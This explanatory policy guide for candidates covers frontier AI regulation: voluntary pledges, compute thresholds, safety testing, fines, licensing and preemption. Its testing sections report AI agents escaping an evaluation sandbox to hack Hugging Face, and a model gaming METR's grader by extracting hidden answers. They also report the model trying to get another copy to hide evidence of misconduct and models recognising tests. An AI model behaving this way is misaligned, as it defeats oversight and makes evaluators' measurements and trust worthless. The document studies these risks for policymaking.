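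In 2023 Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Many people in the field considered this the strongest promise any developer had made. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, the part of the policy that could have made it fall behind competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on. The company continued to publish safety goals and risk reports.

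On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). But nobody could sue over that decision or order the company to restore the promise. SB 53 lets a large developer make such a change if it publishes the new version of its framework and its reasons within 30 days.

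An invented example shows why Kaplan's argument is hard to dismiss. Suppose two developers can each wait three months to run more safety tests. If both wait, each loses $1 billion. If only one waits, it loses $4 billion as customers leave, and its rival gains $3 billion. Each company's wait also reduces expected accident damage by $2 billion for both itself and its rival.

If both companies wait, each gains $3 billion. If only one waits, it loses $2 billion while the other gains $5 billion. Each company therefore does better by releasing early, whatever the other does, but if both release early, neither gains anything. A rule that binds both companies can fix this, but a promise by only one can't. This also explains why OpenAI's decision was easier to keep to than Anthropic's. Delaying one model temporarily costs a limited amount, whereas a company that pauses with no fixed end could lose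 its whole market position.

### When voluntary promises are worth having

Voluntary schemes are quick to set up. Six companies signed the accord in an afternoon, while New York's RAISE Act passed the legislature in June 2025 and takes effect in January 2027. Voluntary schemes also draw on people who know the technology. In 2023 few officials could have written a sensible test for whether a model helps with biological weapons, but developers had already begun trying to write one. These schemes can also cross borders. The signatories in Seoul included Zhipu AI from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates.

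Perhaps the best argument for voluntary commitments is that they can serve as a draft of later law. Companies agreed in Seoul to write safety frameworks, and California made this a legal duty the following year. By then legislators could see what real frameworks looked like and which parts companies tended to leave out. The 2023 commitments were explicitly meant to last only until regulation covered much the same ground. A candidate who worries about writing bad rules too early can therefore reasonably begin with voluntary commitments.

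Experience in other industries offers some guidance on when companies keep their promises. American chemical manufacturers launched Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme, after the 1984 Bhopal disaster in India. In its early years, it had no outside inspections or real penalties. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than companies that had not joined. The programme may have attracted companies that wanted a better reputation without paying to improve their performance.

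Nuclear power companies did better. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades every American plant. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how the institute discussed the grades in front of the assembled chief executives, who knew that another accident anywhere could ruin them all. The public does not see the grades, but poor ones can raise a plant's insurance costs. If this pressure failed, a federal regulator had the power to shut plants down.

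The accord has more in common with the early Responsible Care programme. It requires outside evaluators, which the chemical companies lacked, but no common inspector compares the six companies, and none of them loses anything by doing badly. A candidate who wants to rely on the accord could call for an evaluator that the companies jointly fund but none controls, or for federal contracts to depend on a good report. The candidate should also say what would change their mind, for example: "If any of the six has not published an outside evaluation by the end of 2027, I will vote to make it compulsory." This pledge leaves the companies free to act first and gives them a reason to do so.

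## Safety testing: which models, when, by whom, and what a failure triggers

A candidate who wants to make outside evaluation compulsory needs a law that defines which models must be tested and requires the tests early enough that the company can still act on a bad result. The law must also specify who runs the tests, what access the testers get, and what the company must do if its model fails. The White House accord left these matters to the companies.

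### Which models need testing

Developers rarely say whether a model passes the 10^26 threshold in the three state laws, but anyone who knows its size and the amount of text it learned from can estimate its training compute:

> training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model learns, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. To predict a token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six per parameter for each token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and only these "active" parameters count toward the total.

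A very large model, with 500 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, would therefore need about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) operations to train, or 6 × 10^25. That is 40 percent below California's threshold of 10^26 but six times the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the developer would have to test the model under EU rules and might have no obligations under California's.

The formula covers only the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. SB 53 also counts this stage, fine-tuning and other material changes, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's count also goes beyond the original training run, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York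 Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Each token in an attempt takes about two operations per parameter to produce and six more to learn from. The developer in the example would reach 10^26 operations once the model had produced and learned from another 10 trillion tokens, half as many as it saw in the first stage.

Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, which puts them below the threshold in the state laws. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, that figure already includes reinforcement learning, so counting it would not bring these models under the laws. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models may still be above the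 threshold.

California treats Anthropic as a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold. But the company must publish a report at release only for new or substantially modified frontier models, according to the National Law Review. A candidate's testing law that copies the state definition could therefore cover Anthropic but exempt most of the models it released in 2026.

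The gap will widen as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026 could be matched with 10^26 in 2027 and about 3 × 10^25 in 2028. Lowering the threshold to the European figure would cover such models for a while, but it would also cover more developers whose models are well behind the frontier.

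Developers can also train a small model on a large model's answers. This technique, called distillation, can give the small model much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. New York's original RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model, but the amended act does not, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

A law can base its threshold on the company instead of the model. The state laws' $500 million revenue test is easy to check but misses a start-up that has raised billions and sold almost nothing. A spending test would cover such a company. Michigan's House Bill 4668 applies, regardless of compute, to any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. The foundation, a libertarian think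 tank, warns that compliance will become harder if five or ten more states write their own definitions, and would rather states stay aligned with national and international standards.

Another option is loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record on loss and proposed common limits based partly on it. Loss captures improvements in training methods, which a compute count misses. Kaplan finds it useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after that first stage, but notes that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which gives models much of their skill at coding and science.

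California has official criteria for choosing between such measures. When the California Department of Technology recommends changes to SB 53's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them, whether the rule is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. None of the usual measures does well on all three.

| Measure | Can the developer know before training? | Can an outsider check it? | What it can miss |
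|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly | Not without company records; Kaplan says public estimates for Claude have usually been too high | Efficiently trained and distilled models |
| Revenue | Yes | Yes, from company accounts | Well-funded companies with few sales |
| Spending on AI | Mostly | Only with detailed accounts | Cheap copies of expensive models |
| Loss | Only as a forecast | Only with access to the model | Abilities added by reinforcement learning |
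| Measured ability | No | Yes, with access to the model | Abilities that the testers fail to bring out |

A good plan would combine several triggers for testing. Companies above a spending threshold could be required to run a short set of automated tests on every new model, and a high score would trigger full testing. Any model trained with more than 10^26 operations would need full testing whatever its score, so that a developer could not avoid it by using weak automated tests. This is more complicated than a single threshold, and a company might have to screen dozens of minor models a year. But it would catch a dangerous model that took little compute to train, and it would exempt most small firms.

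### What to test for

A plan for frontier AI should name the dangers that models must be tested for, because a company could satisfy a law that required only "safety testing" by checking whether its model uses offensive language. In most serious proposals, these dangers are cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research.

For cyberattacks, testers can build a copy of a company network with realistic weaknesses and see how far the model gets without human help. Biological risk is harder to test because the question is how much the model helps a person. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack. Only some of them have access to the model, and the testers measure how much it raises the success rate.

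Such trials need many participants. Suppose 20 novices have the model and 20 do not, and four people succeed in the first group and one in the second, a fourfold difference. If the same five people would have succeeded anyway, chance alone would put at least four of them in the group with the model about 17 percent of the time. A regulator would have trouble justifying blocking a product with this result, and a developer would have just as much trouble using it to show that the model was safe.

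Tests for loss of control check whether a model can escape its operators' control and whether it tends to try. Testers might give it a task that it can finish only by breaking a rule, or a chance to switch off the software that monitors it. A failed attempt is still important evidence of how the model behaves, so a plan should require developers to report both the model's ability to escape control and its tendency to try.

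Tests of automated AI research measure how much of the work of building the next model an AI system can do. This ability harms nobody directly, but it could speed up progress too much for people to check each new model properly. Testing a single model can't fully measure this risk, since much depends on how the company uses the model. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that companies also report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents involved, and how they allocate computing power.

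### When to test

Safety testing could be due by public release, the deadline California sets for a developer's report. That deadline suits dangers that come from customers, such as a criminal who wants help with a virus, but it is too late for loss of control. A developer's own staff may use a model for months before its release, often as an agent with access to the company's code.

In the best-known AI incident of 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a pre-release cybersecurity evaluation in July escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A plan that calls for more testing of dangerous abilities should therefore also require secure places to do it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

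A thorough schedule would have four stages. The developer runs quick automated tests at intervals during training to catch sudden jumps in ability. It runs fuller tests before its own staff start using the model as an agent. Outside evaluators test the model before release, and the developer repeats the relevant tests after major updates. "Major" needs a definition, because a company can make a model much more capable without retraining it, for instance by giving it new tools or letting many copies work together.

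In November 2026, California state officials recommended independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, against baseline standards set by the state, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Most of these recommendations would need new legislation.

In a June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) argued that assessing a whole company at intervals was much more promising than testing one model on its release for judging the risk that AI agents might act against their operators. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had assessed this risk for agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the notes a model writes to itself while working on a problem.

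The drawback of regular assessments is the time between them. METR's assessment period ended on 16 March, four months before the Hugging Face hack, and a company can start using several new models in four months. A plan could require a regular assessment of each company, and an earlier one after any large jump in its models' abilities.

Every extra testing stage costs money and may delay useful products. The voluntary federal review lasts up to 30 days, which is enough time for automated tests but probably too little to recruit volunteers and run a biology trial. A candidate who promises both a biology trial and a 30-day limit should explain how evaluators could start earlier, perhaps on an unfinished version of the model.

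### Who tests, and what they need

Developers know their models best and can test them every day of training. But they lose money if a model fails a test, so most plans add testing by a government institute, a third-party evaluator or both.

Britain and the United States each set up a government institute to test AI models in 2023. The British one, now called the AI Security Institute, began with £100 million and employed more than 100 technical staff by 2025. The American one, in the Commerce Department, has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation since 2025. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024. Government testers can use classified information about weapons, which private evaluators usually can't, but a new administration can change their priorities or cut their funding.

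A candidate who wants the government to test every frontier model should say how many staff this would require and how much it would cost. Suppose a full evaluation takes ten specialists two months, and covered developers release 30 models a year. The institute would need 50 full-time testers. At $400,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $20 million a year, excluding computing. The $40 million fee in the example Senate pledge would cover that, but the American institute's 2024 budget would not.

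Third-party evaluators can add capacity, but they are few and depend on the companies for access. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but companies have given it model access and free usage, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), a study of how California is carrying out SB 53, concluded that the state would need to strengthen its supply of evaluators. California has begun to do so with SB 813, a new law that creates a framework for independent organisations to assess the safety of AI systems.

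An evaluator's access matters as much as its independence. An evaluator who can only prompt the public version of a model mostly tests its safety filters. To find out what the model can do, the evaluator needs a version without those filters, the raw chain of thought, the tools customers will use with the model, and enough time to learn how to get good work out of it. Judging the risk of internal use also requires records of how the model has behaved inside the company. Anthropic plans to go further by placing evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

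### What happened when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol

An evaluation from June 2026 shows how much can go wrong even when the company cooperates. OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, access to the raw chain of thought, and a version without safety filters. It also supplied a set-up guide for outside assessors and answered METR's questions about key risk claims.

METR tried to measure the model's time horizon using a collection of software tasks, each with an estimate of how long it would take a skilled person. A model with a time horizon of 10 hours succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 10 hours.

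The model kept cheating. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer, and in others it used its early submissions to find out how METR would mark the final one. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
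|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | about 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and had not reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. The judgement may well be right, but it relied partly on the developer's own figures, which outside testing is supposed to check.

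METR focused on what the model could do, because it thought limited ability was the main thing preventing a catastrophic loss of control at the time. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents in which the model had behaved badly, including attempts to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents, but wrote that it might worry more if a later model showed far fewer of them, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. Ruling that out takes deep access to the company's internal systems, so an evaluator cannot do it with a test before release.

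The contract also limited what METR could publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR understood that this review checked only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions or tone afterward. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

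A law could remove this veto by letting the developer redact trade secrets but not conclusions. The evaluator should then have to state whether anything important was redacted. METR did this in its report on the four companies, stating that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions except in cases marked in the text.

### Why a passed test is weak evidence

A failed test usually shows that a model can do something dangerous, while a pass shows only that these testers didn't see it happen in the time they had.

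Models can often recognise a test, and a model that behaves well because it has noticed the test may behave differently with a real customer. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That is encouraging, and the simulation was built from realistic work, but the company acknowledged that models' awareness of being tested limits what such results can show. A model may receive fewer flags because it behaves better or because it has become better at spotting simulations.

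Testers may also miss an ability that the model has. Suppose a model can write a working attack on a hospital network in 2 percent of attempts. A tester who tries 20 times has about a 33 percent chance of seeing it succeed, while a criminal who tries 200 times has about a 98 percent chance. Users also have months to find better instructions and tools, whereas testers may have only a few weeks.

Tests can also miss rare misbehaviour. If a model does nothing wrong in 1,000 independent test runs, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3 in 1,000 runs. An agent that carries out a million tasks a day could therefore still misbehave almost 3,000 times a day. Even this limit assumes that the test runs resemble real use.

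Some dangers have no agreed test. Researchers have no standard way to measure what thousands of agents from different companies might do when they interact, or whether a model would stay obedient after it became much more capable. A plan that requires "proof of safety" on these points would in practice ban the models, and a candidate who wants a ban should say so.

Testing is still useful for catching careless mistakes and openly dangerous models, and for showing officials how fast AI abilities are growing. But a plan that relies on a single test before release also needs other safeguards, such as monitoring after release and better defences for hospitals and power grids.

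### What counts as a failure, and what happens next

The example pledge for a Senate candidate would fine only developers that submit no test results, so a developer could submit terrible results, wait 30 days, and release the model legally. This is a serious gap, and many plans share it because promising tests is much easier than saying which results would keep a popular product off the market.

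A model can have a dangerous ability without failing a safety test. One that knows a great deal about viruses may be valuable to vaccine researchers, and a company may be able to stop other people from misusing it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, company safety frameworks often treat such an ability as intolerable only without sufficient safeguards. A law can do the same by requiring a test of what the model can do and, if it can do something dangerous, a second test of whether the safeguards hold.

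Models with public weights need a stricter rule, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards and the developer can't recall the copies. The evaluator should judge these models with the safeguards removed. This would probably keep some very capable open models from being published. Much of the burden would fall on small companies and researchers who rely on open models, and a candidate who supports the rule should acknowledge that.

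The plan also has to specify what happens when a test result is unclear. If a law had set a 50-hour limit on METR's time horizon, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed by METR's standard method and failed by the other two methods. Counting an unclear result as a pass rewards developers for giving evaluators poor access, while counting it as a failure lets evaluators block a harmless model with a badly designed test. A reasonable compromise is to hold the model back for a short, fixed period while a second evaluator tests it again.

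The consequences can be graded. A developer might limit a model to approved customers until it improved the safeguards, while a model that tried to disable its monitoring would have to stop working as an agent inside the company as well. The Senate candidate could add a paragraph like this:

> The Commerce Department will publish pass marks for each test within a year of the law's passage and review them annually. If a model fails, its developer may not release it, and must restrict its use inside the company, until the developer has fixed the problem and an independent evaluator has confirmed the fix. If a result is unclear, the department will appoint a second evaluator, who will have 45 days to decide. A developer may appeal to a federal court, but the model stays off the market during the appeal.

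Opponents could raise several objections. The department might set the pass marks too low under pressure from the industry, or so high that nothing passed. Forty-five days is a long time when competitors release new models every few weeks. A developer could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in sales even if it won its appeal.

A candidate who thinks the government should not block releases can still specify what a failed test triggers. The plan could require the developer to publish the failed result at least two weeks before release and give every business customer a copy before they sign a contract. The model would still go on sale, but hospitals, banks and insurers could decide whether to use it. This wouldn't protect anyone from criminals who subscribe to the model, and the candidate should be ready to explain why they accept that risk.

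## Enforcement: who can stop a company, and what a breach costs

A rule that keeps a failed model off the market works only if someone can enforce it against a company that wants to sell it. "Strict enforcement" could mean anything from a letter requesting documents to an order to immediately withdraw a product that millions of people use. A serious plan specifies the enforcement power, the official who would hold it, and the evidence that official would need to use it.

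### From asking questions to withdrawing a model

The main powers range from mild to drastic. The times in the table are approximate because they depend on the statute and on how hard the company fights.

| Power | Who could hold it | What they would have to show | How fast it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | A regulator, an attorney general or a committee of Congress | That the information bears on a legal duty or an inquiry | Days to weeks |
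| Inspect the model and records | A regulator or an auditor | Often only that an inspection is due, or that the company's answers leave doubts | Weeks to months |
| Fine | A court, after an attorney general sues, or a regulator | That the company broke a specific duty | Months to years |
| Obtain a court order | A judge, at the government's request | A probable breach, and serious harm if the judge waits | Hours or days for a temporary order, months for a lasting one |
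| License | An agency | Nothing, because the developer must show that the model meets the standard | At once, since the company can't release the model until the agency agrees |
| Withdraw a model | An agency or a court | Whatever the statute requires, from a proven danger to an official's judgement | Hours to weeks |

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to file reports, but the acts themselves give officials little power to ask follow-up questions. New York's new office can, however, add reporting requirements by rule. Congress can issue subpoenas, which are binding demands for documents or testimony. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, House Democrats began preparing before the midterms for a select committee on AI with subpoena power. The House can create such a committee without the Senate or the president, so a House candidate who promises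 to vote for one has a fair chance of getting it created.

Inspectors examine the model and the records directly rather than rely on the company's description. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and a panel of independent experts can alert the Commission's AI Office to a suspected systemic risk. Illinois leaves inspection to a private auditor. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the final text of SB 315, the auditor will see unredacted documents, but state officials who ask for the audit report may receive a copy with the company's redactions.

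To win one of the main fines under the three state laws, an attorney general has to convince a court that the company broke a specific duty. The European Commission can impose a fine without suing, but *Article 101* of the AI Act requires it to hear the company's side first and to find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

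The state acts provide only money penalties for breaches of their main duties, so an attorney general who wanted to stop a release would have to rely on another law. If a law allows it, a federal judge can issue a temporary order blocking the release within hours, even before hearing from the company, but the order normally lasts no more than 14 days.

Large developers may not operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and neither state's act lets officials refuse it because a model is dangerous, so the requirement is not a safety licence. A developer that doesn't file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. A further New York bill would have the state set minimum standards for companies' safety frameworks, but Legilist's bill-tracking page, *S 10456* (2026),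 shows no movement since the bill was introduced in May.

European law comes closest to a general power to withdraw a model from the market. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate". The AI Office can first hold talks with the company, and the Commission can make binding any promises the company makes in them. A company that refuses a request risks a fine, so a very rich developer could in theory pay the fine and keep selling. The power has little effect once a model's weights are public, because the developer no longer controls them, as Khawam points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

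### What the fines amount to

The table compares the maximum fines for two companies, one at the state laws' revenue threshold and one with yearly revenue of $50 billion. California's figure comes from the copy of the act in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). New York's comes from the amendment published by the New York State Senate.

| Law | Maximum fine | Company with $500 million | Company with $50 billion |
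|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.2% of revenue | 0.002% of revenue |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 0.2%, then 0.6% | 0.002%, then 0.006% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $15 million or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.5 billion |

The larger company takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. New York's legislature originally set its maximum fines at $10 million and $30 million, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster. Even the original $10 million maximum would have been 0.02 percent of the larger company's annual revenue. When Illinois adopted the lower figures, its attorney general, Kwame Raoul, called them "a beginning step" and conceded that $3 million might not be enough,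 the law firm Fisher Phillips reports.

Neither California's act nor New York's specifies whether a report that is 30 days late is one violation or 30, so the total fine depends heavily on how a court counts violations. A candidate who wants to strengthen these laws could settle that question without changing the maximum fine.

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard way to judge whether a penalty deters in 1968:

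> expected penalty = chance of being caught and penalised × fine

In a simple model, a fine deters a company if the expected penalty is larger than what the company gains from the breach. Suppose a developer would earn an extra $20 million by breaking the law and releasing a model two weeks before its risk assessment is ready, and has a 50 percent chance of being fined. With a $1 million fine, the expected penalty is $500,000, far less than the gain. The fine would have to exceed $40 million to deter the company. If the chance of being fined were only 10 percent, it would have to exceed $200 million.

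A European fine of $1.5 billion would deter the same breach even if the chance of paying it were 1.4 percent. That comparison somewhat overstates the EU's deterrent, because the Commission has to consider a breach's seriousness and duration, and a late document is unlikely to attract the maximum. Better detection can also partly substitute for bigger fines, since doubling the chance of a penalty raises the expected penalty as much as doubling the fine. The formula may still understate how much a small fine deters, because a company found in breach could also lose customers or face private lawsuits.

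The fine in the example pledge for a Senate candidate, $10 million a week, is too small for the largest companies. It is more than the weekly revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, but only about 1 percent of the weekly revenue of one that earns $50 billion. If the model were popular, the larger company would just pay the fine. The candidate could instead propose making developers give up everything an unlawfully released model earned, plus a percentage of their total revenue.

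A company can't pay more in fines than it is worth. Suppose releasing a model early earns its developer $500 million but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, so the release does society more harm than good. But if the developer is worth $200 billion, its owners can lose no more than that. Their expected loss is only $200 million, so they still gain by releasing the model, however large the fine. To prevent harm on this scale, a government needs the power to stop a model before release.

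### The June 2026 order and the export-control letter

The Trump administration said it opposed licensing, but it has already made a company withdraw its best models. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 Trump delayed an executive order on reporting new models, saying he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China. He signed a slimmer version on 2 June.

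The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) told agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and had the director of the National Security Agency decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Under the order's voluntary framework, the government reviews such a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, whom the company and the government choose together. A model that helped with biological weapons but was poor at cyberattacks would not qualify. The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence.

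Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the letter and its legal background in detail.

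The department did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it probably relied on export-control rules, which let it impose a licence requirement on a company by letter, without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but no government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before. The rules are hard to apply to hosted models, because the customer receives answers while the weights stay on the company's servers. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the law didn't cover it. The department could have tried to list the models themselves as controlled items, but an essay from the Harvard Law Review calls that unlikely, since Trump's officials had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

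The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) that could produce a working cyber weapon. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that were also present in rival models. The Council on Foreign Relations reported other explanations, including a claim that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access without White House permission. The government had published no standard by which an outsider could judge who was right.

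About two weeks after the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, as Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported. Anthropic's two models returned on 1 July.

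Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the resulting arrangement a de facto licensing system. The administration has not released its framework, so it is unclear which models it covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion.

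The description seems fair, since a company that declines the "voluntary" review now knows how quickly it could lose a product. But an ordinary licence usually also gives the company published criteria and a way to appeal. The order's disclaimer offers little protection, because it limits only what that section authorises, and another clause preserves the powers agencies already have. A candidate who promises "no licensing of AI" should say whether they would also stop the Commerce Department from using export letters in this way.

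### Anthropic's draft bill

Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block a model if outside assessment found "unacceptable risks", with protection against political favouritism. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

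The word "imminent" could decide many cases. Suppose tests show that a model raises a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus from 1 percent to 10 percent, but nobody knows of anyone planning to try. A judge could find the danger serious without finding it imminent, and the model would stay on sale until the police discovered a plot. The phrase Amodei used in June, "unacceptable risks", would cover this case much more easily.

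Requiring a court's approval has advantages, as the events of June showed. Under such a law, the Commerce Department would have had to show a judge the jailbreak, and Anthropic could have presented evidence that rival models had the same weakness. A candidate could keep a role for the court but lower the standard for a suspension. For example, an agency might suspend a model for 14 days if it found in writing that the model had failed a published test, but need a court's approval for anything longer.

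### The arguments over licensing

The main argument for licensing is that it applies before anyone is hurt. It also requires the company, which knows the model best, to produce the evidence. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* supports a power to block unsafe models but calls the June version arbitrary and "post-hoc". Opponents reply that nobody can yet prove a frontier model safe, so a licence would have to depend on a few specific tests.

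Some opponents of licensing worry about capture, where a regulator starts to serve the companies it regulates. Large developers can afford lawyers and may welcome rules that keep smaller rivals out. A legislature can reduce this danger by requiring licences only for the most capable models and keeping industry representatives off the body that decides on them. The agency would still depend on companies for technical knowledge, and a small developer that caught up with the leaders would still need a licence.

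Licensing also causes delay. The usual remedy is a deadline, but the law must specify what happens when the agency misses it. If the model counts as approved, an administration that dislikes licensing can defeat the law by hiring too few reviewers. If the model counts as refused, a shortage of reviewers keeps useful products off the market. American drug regulation offers a partial solution, in which drug companies have paid fees since 1992 to fund reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration. The agency has agreed to target times for its decisions, and approvals have become much faster.

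Foreign competition makes delay more worrying. A commentary in Lawfare argues that denying access to American models could speed up the move to Chinese ones. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese models with public weights rose from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. Those figures come from one platform, and low prices probably explain part of the growth. Still, an American licence would do little about dangerous models that anyone can download from abroad.

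A licence for published weights could also fail in court. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. American courts are deeply suspicious of laws that require permission to publish. Vagle (2026) finds it unclear in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* whether weights count as speech, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licence either way. A candidate should expect a lawsuit and ask Congress for explicit authority, since courts have become less willing to let agencies claim large new powers under old statutes.

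After June, the hardest objection to dismiss is that licensing could be abused politically. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order against a company the Pentagon was already fighting in court. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that this administration prefers broad discretion to ordinary rulemaking. Supporters of licensing can answer that the abuse happened without a licensing law, and that a good one would require the same tests for every company and written reasons for each refusal. But a president could still pressure the agency, and routine licensing would give that pressure more chances to succeed.

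### One national standard, or a lower one

Federal preemption could end the state fines. The main proposal is a draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, known as the Great American AI Act. Mollenkamp reported that two more members from each party joined them in releasing it. According to Your AI Reference (2026), a news digest, large developers would face outside audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day in exchange for three years of preemption.

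Supporters of preemption argue that companies should follow one set of rules, especially for risks that cross state lines. Today a single set would simplify compliance only modestly, because the three state acts are so similar. The argument becomes stronger if the states diverge, for instance if New York adopts minimum safety standards and other states choose different ones.

A national standard could be stricter than state law, though critics fear it would be weaker. If a developer failed to publish a required document for 90 days, the maximum penalty would be $90 million under the federal draft, compared with $1 million in California if a court counted the failure as one violation. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judges that it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides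 so many state laws. One of these is a California law that requires developers to summarise their training data, which has little to do with catastrophic risk.

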